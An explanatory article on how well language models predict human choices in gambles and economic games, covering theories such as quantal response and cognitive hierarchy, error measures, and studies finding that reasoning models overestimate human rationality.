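# Calibrating language models' predictions of human behavior with behavioral data

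## What does it mean to calibrate a model's predictions of human choices?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict the next words in an enormous store of text, which enables them to answer questions in ordinary language. Researchers in economics, psychology and marketing increasingly use them to forecast human behavior, such as whether a buyer will accept a price, how a player will move in a game, or which of two gambles most people will take. The forecasts often err in one direction. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' forecasts with human choices in nearly ten thousand gambling problems. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they predicted that people would choose the option with the highest average payoff far more consistently than people do.

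Calibration means bringing a model's predicted choice frequencies closer to those that experimenters observe in people. If a model predicts that 95% of people will take a gamble and 60% do, calibration should move the prediction toward 60%. Preferably, it should also improve predictions for gambles that have not yet been tested on people. Calibration uses behavioral data, which are records of choices that people made in experiments or games, often for real money. These differ from survey opinions and ratings of a chatbot's answers, since a person who prefers fair and cooperative answers as a rater may still bluff when playing for money.

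### Predicting, simulating and playing

Suppose someone can have 5 dollars for certain or a coin-flip chance at 12 dollars. A researcher can ask a model to predict what share of people will take the coin flip, or to simulate a participant by choosing as if it were one. Liu and colleagues tried both on the same set of gambles. A model can also play, which means it makes the choice as itself. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 standard games in this way.

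Simulating a player and playing the game can be hard to tell apart, since the difference may come down to a phrase in the prompt. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) asked eight models how much money they would request in a simple game, to test whether the answers could replace those of human subjects. Prompting a model to act as a rational player or as a human one changed the answers, although the rules stayed the same.

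Skill at a game does not make a model good at predicting what other players will do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) argue in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* that a model that played exactly as game theory prescribes would predict people poorly, because people systematically depart from what the theory prescribes.

There are several ways to get a percentage out of a model. Shapira and colleagues stopped the text just before the answer, read off the probabilities of the possible answer words ("accept", "reject") and rescaled them to add up to one. Liu and colleagues asked for the same decision many times and counted the answers, or asked for the percentage directly. With step-by-step reasoning, the models they checked gave the same answer every time, so counting could only produce 0 or 100%.

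### Theories of choice

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The coin flip for 12 dollars has an expected value of 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6 dollars, so a person who cared only about expected value would always choose it over the certain 5 dollars. But people tend to avoid risk when gains are likely, and many would take the 5 dollars.

In a game, the payoff also depends on what the counterpart (the other player, human or AI) does. A best response is the move with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the counterpart will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The strategies may be mixed, meaning that a player picks at random among several moves with fixed probabilities.

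Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, separate equilibrium into two assumptions, that players respond rationally to their beliefs and that their beliefs about one another are correct. The second assumption is harder to satisfy. In the "beauty contest" game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium everyone picks zero. Experimental groups usually average between 20 and 35, so a player who picks zero will generally lose, and a forecaster who predicts zero will be far off. Equilibrium can forecast well in other games. When players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only some of them, the number who enter is very close to the equilibrium, even on the first try.

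One family of theories drops the assumption of correct beliefs. In a level-k model, a level-0 player follows some simple rule, often choosing at random; a level-1 player best responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues changes one thing: a player who reasons k steps best responds to the whole mixture of players who reason fewer steps, in their true proportions. The share of players at each step follows a Poisson distribution,

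f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. At τ = 1.5, the value that Camerer and colleagues suggest for general use, about 22% of players do no strategic thinking, 33% do one step, 25% two and 13% three.

Another family drops exact maximization. Under quantal response people choose with errors, and they make costly errors less often than cheap ones. In the usual logistic form, the probability of choosing option a is

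P(a) = exp(λ · u(a)) / Σ exp(λ · u(b))

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a and the sum runs over all the options b. The precision λ governs how sharply choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0 people choose at random; as λ grows without limit they best respond. For the coin flip, worth 6 dollars against 5, a λ of 0.4 means that about 60% of people take the gamble, and a λ of 3 means that about 95% do. Much of the error that calibration has to remove looks like this, as if the model had the right payoffs and far too high a λ. The number has no meaning apart from its units, however: a λ that suits payoffs in dollars must shrink a hundredfold when the same payoffs are in cents.

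McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, turned this rule into an equilibrium concept, in which everyone makes such errors and correctly anticipates everyone else's. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe the change as one from best responses to "better responses". Quantal response equilibrium still assumes correct beliefs but drops exact maximizing, whereas the cognitive hierarchy roughly keeps exact maximizing and drops correct beliefs. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, tested five established models on ten pooled published datasets, with 142 games and 13,863 choices. The model that predicted best combined the two ideas, with limited steps of reasoning and payoff-sensitive errors.

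### The 11–20 money request game

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game in which a player's choice almost directly reveals their level of reasoning. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other player gets 20 shekels more. The obvious unreflective request is 20, the most a player can be sure of getting. A level-1 player undercuts that by asking for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and a level-3 player asks for 17.

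No single request is an equilibrium, because another request always earns more against it. In the mixed equilibrium, players choose among requests that earn the same on average. Asking for 20 earns 20 for sure. Asking for 19 earns 19, plus another 20 if the counterpart asks for 20, so the two requests are worth the same when the counterpart asks for 20 with a probability of 5%. Repeating this step gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, and the remaining 25% goes to 15. Every request from 15 to 20 then earns 20 shekels on average, while a request of 14 earns only 19.

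Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics undergraduates in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. They gave two variants to other students. In the "cycle" version, a request of 20 also earns the bonus if the counterpart asks for 11. In the "costless" version, every request below 20 pays a flat 17 shekels plus any bonus, so further undercutting costs nothing. All figures are percentages.

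| Request | Level | Equilibrium (basic and cycle) | Students, basic | Students, cycle | Students, costless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 15 |
| 19 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 47 | 40 |
| 18 | 2 | 15 | 30 | 22 | 21 |
| 17 | 3 | 20 | 32 | 10 | 9 |
| 16 | 4 | 25 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 13 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 11 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

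In the basic game, 74% of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium. Only 7% asked for 15 or 16, which make up half of all requests in equilibrium. The explanations that students wrote afterwards mostly fit the level-k account for requests of 17 to 19. Students who made lower requests often said they had guessed, and only one described 16 as a fourth step of reasoning. The cycle version is perhaps more telling, because its rule change doesn't affect the equilibrium, yet the share of students who asked for 19 was about four times as high as in the basic game.

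These theories need calibrating too. A cognitive hierarchy fitted to the basic game has an average of 2.36 steps of reasoning. Camerer and colleagues recommend 1.5 as a general value, and Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate between 0.51 and 0.59 from their pooled data. Anyone forecasting behavior in a new game has to choose which of these values to use.

### Where a correction can enter a language model

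A base model has been trained only to predict the next piece of text. It continues whatever document it is given, including a half-finished record of an experiment. Developers make a post-trained model by training a base model further to follow instructions, reason through problems or give answers that raters like. The familiar chatbots are post-trained. Shapira and colleagues point out that nearly all research that uses language models as proxies for people also uses post-trained models.

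Some corrections change only the prompt. They may add advice about human behavior, a description of the person to imitate, or in-context examples, which are sample cases such as ten gambles with the percentage of people who took each. These corrections don't change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, so the effect disappears when the added text is removed. Fine-tuning changes the parameters themselves. The researcher runs the model on many recorded decisions and adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the model gives higher probability to the choices people made. The change lasts, and it can also affect how the model answers unrelated questions.

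### Measuring the error

If 60% of people take the coin flip, the squared error of a forecast is the square of its distance from 0.60. A forecast of 95% has a squared error of 0.35² = 0.1225, and a forecast of 65% has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025. The mean squared error is the average squared error over many problems.

The other common measure is negative log-likelihood, or log loss. It is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what each person did, changing the sign, and averaging over people. For the 95% forecast, this is −(0.6 × ln 0.95 + 0.4 × ln 0.05), or about 1.23.

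| Forecast | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1225 | 1.23 |
| 65% | 0.0025 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.69 |

No forecast for the group can have a log loss below about 0.67, because people disagree with one another and even a perfect forecast of the percentages leaves each individual's choice uncertain. The amount by which log loss exceeds this floor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here 0.56 for the 95% forecast and 0.005 for the 65% one. Some studies use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related symmetric measure that stays finite even when a forecast gives zero probability to something that happened. In the table, the overconfident 95% forecast does much worse than a 50% forecast, even though it favors the right option. Accuracy, the share of choices that match the forecast's favorite option, would miss this because the 95% and 65% forecasts both score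 60%. Wright and Leyton-Brown reject accuracy as a measure for this reason.

Log loss is infinite when a forecast gives zero probability to a choice that someone makes. In 82% of the games that Wright and Leyton-Brown collected, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to some move that people made, so the researchers mixed the equilibrium with a share of purely random choices. Even with this fix, the equilibrium predicts people's choices in the 11–20 data poorly. With the most favorable share of randomness, around 40%, its log loss is about 2.17, compared with 2.30 for a forecast that treats all ten requests as equally likely. The lowest achievable loss is about 1.77.

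Many papers instead report correlation, which measures whether forecasts rise and fall along with human choices but ignores how far apart the two are. If 55%, 60% and 65% of people choose the first option in three problems, forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% have a perfect correlation of 1, even though they miss by 45, 10 and 25 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2024, reason step by step, its correlation with human choices improved from 0.58 to 0.63, but its mean squared error worsened from 0.137 to 0.160. The all-or-nothing answers that step-by-step reasoning produced probably explain part of the increase in error. Shapira and colleagues also rank models by correlation, so the models that rank highest in their comparisons order choices better but don't necessarily predict better percentages.

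### New people and new tasks

A low error means little if the forecaster has already seen the answers, so researchers hold out some data for testing. Which data they hold out matters a great deal. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) illustrates this with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Suppose people with 20 dollars to divide give away between 6 and 9, and a researcher fits a prompt to half of these people and tests it on the other half. The prompt "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" will pass easily, but it makes no sense when there are only 5 dollars to divide. The prompt "You are self-interested but fair" might do equally well with 20 dollars and still work with 5, but the researcher can't distinguish the two prompts by testing them on held-out people in the 20-dollar game.

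Wright and Leyton-Brown went beyond testing on held-out people by splitting their data by game, so that no game appeared in both the fitting and the test data. But all their games were of one kind, in which two players move once and at the same time. A new-task test requires kinds of experiments or games that were absent from the calibration data. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) comes closer to that by training on 170 studies and testing on 40 others. The choice of measure also matters, because the predicted distributions improved on the unseen studies but accuracy on single responses did not necessarily improve.

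New tasks tend to be tested on new participants, which makes results harder to compare. Manning and Horton ran a version of the money request game with numbers from 1 to 10 on an online sample. The most common choice was 8, whereas the Tel Aviv students' most common choice would correspond to 7, and the online participants' choices were more evenly spread. A fixed population of level-k reasoners would have played both versions the same way. It is hard to say whether the numbers, the participants or chance caused the difference.

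A model can also already know a task that is missing from the calibration data, if its training text included the published results. Gao and colleagues picked the 11–20 game partly because it is less famous than the beauty contest, and the models they tested in 2024 could recite the instructions for the classic games but not for this one. But the training text of later models may well include Arad and Rubinstein's table. It is safer to invent games that no published text describes and pay people to play them.

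## Do uncorrected models overestimate how rational people are?

Models that reason step by step about gambles with stated odds overestimate how rational people are by a wide margin. Models that answer at once make other errors, and the results from games are mixed. The most detailed evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who used choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems that each ask people to choose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The researchers dropped the problems that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback, which left 9,831.

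### Gambles

The five models, all from 2024, were Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B from Meta, Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, and GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI. They predicted which gamble one person would choose, predicted what percentage of people would choose each gamble, and chose as if they were participants. Claude 3 Opus did only the first of these tasks because it was expensive to run. Each prompt had two versions, one with instructions to answer immediately and one with instructions to think step by step first.

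The table shows how the models' predictions of one person's choice correlate with people's actual choices and with the expected-value rule, which always picks the gamble with the higher expected value. Human choices correlate 0.48 with the rule.

| Model | With people, immediate | With people, reasoning | With the rule, immediate | With the rule, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
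| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not run | 0.58 | not run | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

With reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value in 97% of problems. Each prediction names a single gamble, so the mean squared error between its predictions and the expected-value rule, 0.028, is the share of problems on which they disagree. The human figures appear to count only the majority's choice in each problem, because a correlation of 0.48 and a mean squared error of 0.258 are compatible only in that case. If so, the majority chose the higher-value gamble in about 74% of problems. The results were similar when GPT-4o was asked to choose as a participant. Its choices then correlated 0.93 with the rule and 0.60 with people's choices.

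When GPT-4o answered immediately, it instead underestimated how rational people are, predicting that they would choose the higher-value gamble in only 64% of problems. To explain such answers, Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate predictions. The best fit was a mixture in which the model predicts roughly rational choices most of the time and otherwise ignores the probabilities, as if a 1% chance of a prize were as good as a 99% chance.

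People depart from the expected-value rule in a known pattern, which a forecaster who applies the rule will miss. People tend to take risks for a small chance of a gain and avoid risks that carry a small chance of a loss, which is why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. When the probabilities are moderate or large, they tend to avoid risk with gains and take risks with losses.

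The prompt may have encouraged the models to choose by expected value. It described a person who chooses "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to an instruction to calculate. But it also said that the person would receive 10% of the reward as a bonus, or nothing if the reward was negative, so the option with the higher expected value is not always the better choice. For example, a certain loss of 5 dollars has a higher expected value than a coin flip between losing 20 dollars and winning 5 (−5 against −7.50), but it never pays a bonus, whereas the coin flip pays 50 cents half the time. If the participants faced the same terms, some of their choices about losses that looked irrational were sensible.

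When Liu and colleagues gave the decision-maker an age and a gender, GPT-4o's reasoned predictions stayed as close to the rule as before, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. When they replaced the person with a monkey, the correlation with the rule fell to 0.87, and the correlation with human choices rose to 0.63, from between 0.53 and 0.55 for the human profiles. GPT-4o could evidently predict less rational behavior if the prompt called for it, but it didn't do so for people.

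### How much of the gap comes from all-or-nothing answers?

Some of the squared error must come from the single answers being all-or-nothing. That cannot explain why GPT-4o's answers matched the expected-value rule in 97% of problems and the human majority in about 74%, because both figures count one answer per problem.

With reasoning, asking for percentages instead of single answers lowered the mean squared error from 0.164 to 0.128 for GPT-4o and from 0.160 to 0.120 for GPT-4-Turbo, so the format accounts for perhaps a quarter of the error. The correlation with the expected-value rule dropped only to 0.85 for both models, and the correlation with people hardly changed.

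What remains is mostly overconfidence, and the published figures are enough to estimate how much. If a model's single answers and people's choices both split about evenly between the two options, then

mean squared error = 0.25 + s² − r · s

where r is the correlation between the forecasts and the human percentages and s is the standard deviation of the human percentages across problems. The results of all five models fit an s of about 0.22. This means that a forecaster who answered 50% every time would have a mean squared error of s², or about 0.05, less than half that of GPT-4o's percentages. It also gives the best way to soften GPT-4o's single answers, which is to read every "A" as a forecast that about 64% of people will choose A.

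| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with reasoning, single answers | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o with reasoning, percentages | 0.128 |
| 50% for every gamble | about 0.05 |
| GPT-4o's single answers, softened to 64% | about 0.03 |

GPT-4o picked the more popular gamble in roughly three out of four problems but greatly overestimated its popularity. The model's percentages were typically about 44 points away from 50%, whereas the human percentages were about 22 points away. Predicting 64% for whichever gamble GPT-4o favored, a number estimated from human data, would have removed most of the error. Some error would have remained because the same 64% would apply whether people were closely divided or mostly agreed.

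### People make a similar mistake about each other

Language models learn about people largely from what people write, and people also overestimate how rational others are. Liu and colleagues tested whether models share this expectation by adapting an experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues (2017). Participants saw 47 choices another person had made between bags of candy and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular candy. Someone who takes one black candy over a bag of four others presumably likes black candy a lot, while taking the only bag available reveals nothing about the person's preferences. Another version used electric shocks instead of candy.

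People's rankings of candy choices correlated 0.98 with those of a rational model, which assumes that people choose better options more often and infers their tastes from their choices. The language models compared all 1,081 pairs of the 47 choices. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.97 with the human one, and even Llama-3-8B reached 0.66. For shocks, people's inferences differed more from the rational model's, and GPT-4o's correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the rational model's (0.74 at best).

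So GPT-4o could reproduce how people interpret one another's choices while misjudging what people choose. This could explain why its simulated people seem believable, since readers expect the same of people. But the link is only suggestive, because inferring tastes from choices is a different task from predicting choices between gambles, and Liu and colleagues did not ask people to make those predictions. They cite an experiment by Faro and Rottenstreich (2006) in which people did predict others' choices between gambles. The participants expected others to be risk-averse or risk-seeking in the right situations, but less so than they really were.

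### Beauty contests

Games are harder to interpret, because a move reflects both a belief about other people and a response to that belief. In *Strategizing with AI* (*Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, 2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues tested five models on 16 versions of the beauty contest taken from five earlier experiments with people. The versions differed in the number of players, the fraction of the average that wins and the description of the opponents. Each model answered every version 50 times, for 4,000 answers. The prompt did not mention prizes.

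The table shows four versions with 18 players. The winning target is the human average multiplied by one-half or two-thirds.

| Opponents | Fraction | Human average | Winning target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Undergraduates | 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
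| First-year economics students | 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference | 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Of the 20 model averages, 18 are below the human average. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models play in a more sophisticated way than people and tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than people do. HSE University's own account, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, goes further and reports that the models often play "too smart" and lose.

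The results only partly support this. A player who predicts the average perfectly should choose the winning target, which is below the average, and nine of the 20 model averages are above that target. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12.7 in the first version, almost exactly the winning target against those undergraduates. GPT-4o's 20.4 in the same game would be a best response to an average of about 41, so if GPT-4o was responding to a belief about the students at all, it underestimated how rational they were. Llama 4 Maverick is the clear case of overestimation, with averages below the target in all four versions.

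The prompt adds to the ambiguity because it described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, which encourages the model to simulate one of them. Good simulations of the undergraduates would average 27, while a good player would choose 13 or 14. Claude's answer could therefore be either a bad simulation of the undergraduates or an excellent attempt to win.

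The models adjusted to their opponents, sometimes too much. All five chose lower numbers against conference audiences than against students, and lower numbers against people who scored high on a test of careful thinking than against those who scored low. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 17 against the low scorers and almost zero against the high scorers. The experts at the game theory conference actually averaged 19, far from the equilibrium that Llama 4 Maverick played against them.

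The models were not fully rational either. When only two people play, the lower number always wins, so zero can never lose. None of the 500 answers to the two-player versions gave this argument, and against first-year students the models averaged between 19 and 26. Llama 4 Maverick's answers also depended on the wording. Its average in the first version rose from 2 to about 10 when Alekseenko and colleagues paraphrased the rules, and fell to zero when they presented the game as a television show. In a separate set of Llama models playing that version, the average fell from 49 for the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, to 21 for the largest, with 405 billion. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 28, close to the students' 27, but this does not show that it reasoned as they did.

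### Other games, other errors

One small model came much closer to human play in a study of cooperation. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) used 121 games that more than five hundred visitors had played at a games festival in Barcelona. In each game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each earns 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns between 0 and 10 points and the other between 5 and 15, depending on the game. Some of the games are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, while in others cooperating is always best.

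Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters played each game 20 times. The comparison is between the shares that cooperated in each game.

| Source of play | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Squared error against people | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.031 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.065 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.091 | 0.60 |
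| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 0.096 | 1 |

People cooperated 48% of the time. Llama predicted their pattern of cooperation across games better than the equilibrium did, while Qwen stayed close to the equilibrium. Mistral resembled neither people nor the equilibrium. It cooperated most of the time, an error that has little to do with overestimating people's rationality.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues left Llama uncorrected only in the sense that they neither changed its parameters nor showed it human choices. When they asked for a one-word answer, its cooperation looked almost random. Its choices matched the human pattern after they rewrote the instructions several times, led it through the payoffs step by step, and used Qwen to filter out answers with faulty logic. They already had the human results, so the match is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance. Still, the same procedure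 brought Qwen's choices close to equilibrium, so it doesn't push every model toward human play. Llama's result also shows that step-by-step reasoning doesn't always lead to the equilibrium answer.

In some other games, models are less sophisticated than people. Most models reason less deeply than people in the 11–20 game, for example. In *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026), people and models competed at dividing 100 campaign trips among nine states, with each state won by the candidate who made more trips there. No single allocation is best, so success depends on anticipating what others will do. More than 200 people entered, and they took all of the top ten places even when there were as many model strategies as human ones. The winning entry in the first two tournaments sent 21 trips to each of two states, just enough to beat anyone who chose the round number 20. The models'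 allocations were simpler and more stereotyped.

Models can also miss regularities in a particular person's behavior over many rounds, whether or not that behavior is rational. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models predict the moves of players with consistent motives, such as greed or aversion to risk. The best models came close to human accuracy. But people use what they learn about a player's motives, while the models' accuracy did not improve from round to round. The models also failed to apply what they had seen of a player to the inspection game, in which, typically, an employer decides whether to check on an employee, who decides whether to work.

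In the inspection game, a model that fails to learn can look strategically sophisticated. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) fitted theories of learning to the moves of people and models. Under an ordinary prompt, no learning theory explained the play of Google's Gemini better than a fixed mixed equilibrium, which ignores earlier rounds. When the prompt made Gemini predict its opponent's move before choosing its own, its play fit far better with a theory in which players learn how their moves influence their opponent. Equilibrium-like play therefore doesn't prove that a model assumed its opponent was rational, because the model may not have been modeling its opponent much at all.

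### Do newer models make the same error?

Newer reasoning models choose between gambles even more rationally. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles. The study varied the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. It also replaced the stated odds in some prompts with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs.

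The choices of leading reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, correlated between 0.86 and 1 with those of a perfect expected-value maximizer. For leading conversational models, which answer without extended reasoning, the correlation was below 0.5. For humans it was only 0.14, though Ge and colleagues think this is so low because they selected gambles on which people depart strongly from maximizing expected value. Training for mathematics seems to explain much of the difference between the models, since the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B chose far more like the maximizer than the ordinary version did.

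The less rational models' choices were only slightly closer to people's, and no leading model's choices correlated more than 0.42 with people's. The order of the options and their framing as gains or losses affected the conversational models considerably more than they affected people, so these models' irrationality differed from people's. Replacing stated odds with past payoffs, which leaves less to calculate, moved every leading model closer to people and further from the maximizer, with the largest shift in the conversational models.

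In shopping decisions, by contrast, recent models are sensitive to context. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Before each choice, the prompt added a detail that suggested either pleasure or practicality, such as whether the purchase was a small treat or an ordinary errand, while the products and prices stayed the same. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after a detail that suggested pleasure. People respond in the same direction. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, such details should make price matter less to people and quality matter more, but only 26% of the combinations of model and type of detail showed both changes. Neither larger size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably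 made the models less sensitive to context.

Both of these studies measured what models choose for themselves. They show that strong reasoning models still lean toward expected value when the odds are stated, but not that these models would predict the same choices for other people. In 2024, GPT-4o's predictions and simulated choices followed expected value about equally closely, which makes a similar result likely for its successors but doesn't prove it.

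### When the error is excess rationality

Excess rationality describes a model's errors well when the prompt supplies everything needed to calculate a best answer and the model calculates it. Examples include forecasts for gambles with stated odds, especially by reasoning models, and Llama 4 Maverick's near-zero choices in beauty contests. These errors tend to be in the same direction, and softening the forecasts or lowering the precision λ can remove much of them.

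Models don't overestimate people's rationality if they ignore probabilities, respond to the order of the options, cooperate too readily or learn nothing from a player's earlier moves. Softening these models' forecasts may still make them less overconfident, but it can't supply the missing information about what people do. Researchers can't tell from poor predictions alone whether a model overestimates rationality or errs in one of these other ways. To find out which correction is worth trying, they need to compare the model's predictions with both human choices and the rational benchmark on the same problems.

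## Does telling the model about behavioral economics help?

Advice about human behavior often moves a model's answers toward human ones, but seldom by the right amount, and not in every model. It is the easiest correction to try because it needs no behavioral data or training. A researcher can ask the model to answer as a human would, or write a longer prompt that summarizes what psychologists know about people's biases. The most demanding approach is to give the model an equation for how people decide, with a value for each parameter, and ask the model to apply it.

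### Asking for a human answer

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the simple request on the St. Petersburg game. A player pays a fee and flips a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip pays 2 dollars, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 1 dollar to the expected value (half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8), so the expected value is infinite, but people offer only a small sum to play.

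Huang and colleagues asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the game. Most bids looked human even when the prompt didn't mention humans. With some randomness in the answers, 26 models named a finite amount, and the median bid was 10 dollars. The bids stopped looking human when the rules changed. In one variation, the game ended after 20 flips, which lowers its expected value to 21 dollars. In that version, 26 models went to the mathematical limit, mostly by bidding exactly 21 dollars. At least 12 models must therefore have bid more for the shortened game than for the full one, although the full game always pays at least as much.

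Three other variations allowed 100 plays, changed the player's wealth, or gave the player a low-, middle- or high-paid occupation. Huang and colleagues then added the words "Imagine you are a human" and compared the 112 response patterns (28 models in four variations) with and without them. With the randomness turned off, the number of human-like patterns rose from 13 to 27, and the number that followed a mathematical limit fell from 53 to 40. But 73 of the 112 patterns stayed in the same non-human category. The phrase removed some extreme bids, but bids showed little consistent movement up or down. In 140 comparisons, the bid fell in 32, stayed the same in 86 and rose in 22.

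The phrase improved 41 patterns when the prompt made the models calculate the expected value first, compared with 23 when it didn't, perhaps because the calculation had already pushed more models to the limit.

These counts depend on Huang and colleagues' definition of human-like behavior, which they took from earlier research without having people play the same variations. To count as human-like, a bid for the 20-flip game had to be lower than the bid for the full game. But the chance of 20 tails in a row is about one in a million, and many people would probably ignore it and bid the same for both games. Some of the unchanged patterns may therefore be closer to human behavior than their label suggests.

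Other one-line instructions also have small effects. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) told 12 models from 2022 to 2024 to think of themselves as real-world retail investors. On questions about preferences, such as which risks to take, rational answers became about 4 percentage points less common, but human-like answers did not become significantly more common.

### A summary of known biases

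A longer prompt can describe what is distinctive about human choices. The best-known account is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point instead of as total wealth. They weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, care less about each extra dollar as the amounts grow, and give small probabilities too much weight.

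Bini and colleagues used three questions to test these ideas. The first offers a choice between 500 dollars for certain and a coin flip for 1,000, then the same choice with losses. The second offers a bet with an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100. The third offers a choice between a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 dollars and a certain 5 dollars, again for gains and then for losses. Bini and colleagues classed an answer as human-like if it was irrational under expected utility theory and matched what most people choose.

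They wanted to make the models more rational. They started with one sentence asking the model to act as a rational investor. They then added either a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility or a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings. The summary ended with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Added to the prompt | Compared with | Rational answers | Human-like answers |
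|---|---|---|---|
| "Rational investor" sentence | Nothing added | +4 | −3 |
| Four-step procedure | "Rational investor" sentence | −10 (not significant) | +9 (not significant) |
| Summary of biases | "Rational investor" sentence | −29 | +20 |

Warning the models about human biases made them more biased. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Another possibility is that the summary revealed the human answers. It described people as avoiding risk with gains and taking risks with losses, which is how people answer the question about 500 and 1,000 dollars. It also compared losing 100 dollars with gaining 100, much like the bet to win 110 or lose 100. A model influenced by these descriptions but only a little by the final instruction would answer like a person.

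Someone who wants investment advice needs a model that avoids the biases, while a forecaster needs one that expects them in other people. Both could use the same prompt except for the last sentence. This failed attempt at correction is mildly encouraging for the forecaster, because describing human behavior moved the models' answers toward the human pattern even though the prompt told them to resist it. But Bini and colleagues asked the models to make their own choices, not to predict what people would choose, and the 20-point estimate is imprecise.

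More human-like answers don't necessarily make better forecasts, either. With nothing added to the prompt, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the majority's answers to the question about 500 and 1,000 dollars in all 100 attempts, while Llama 3 70B never did. Neither result shows what percentage of people choose that way. On the one-in-a-thousand question, none of the four models ever gave the human pattern.

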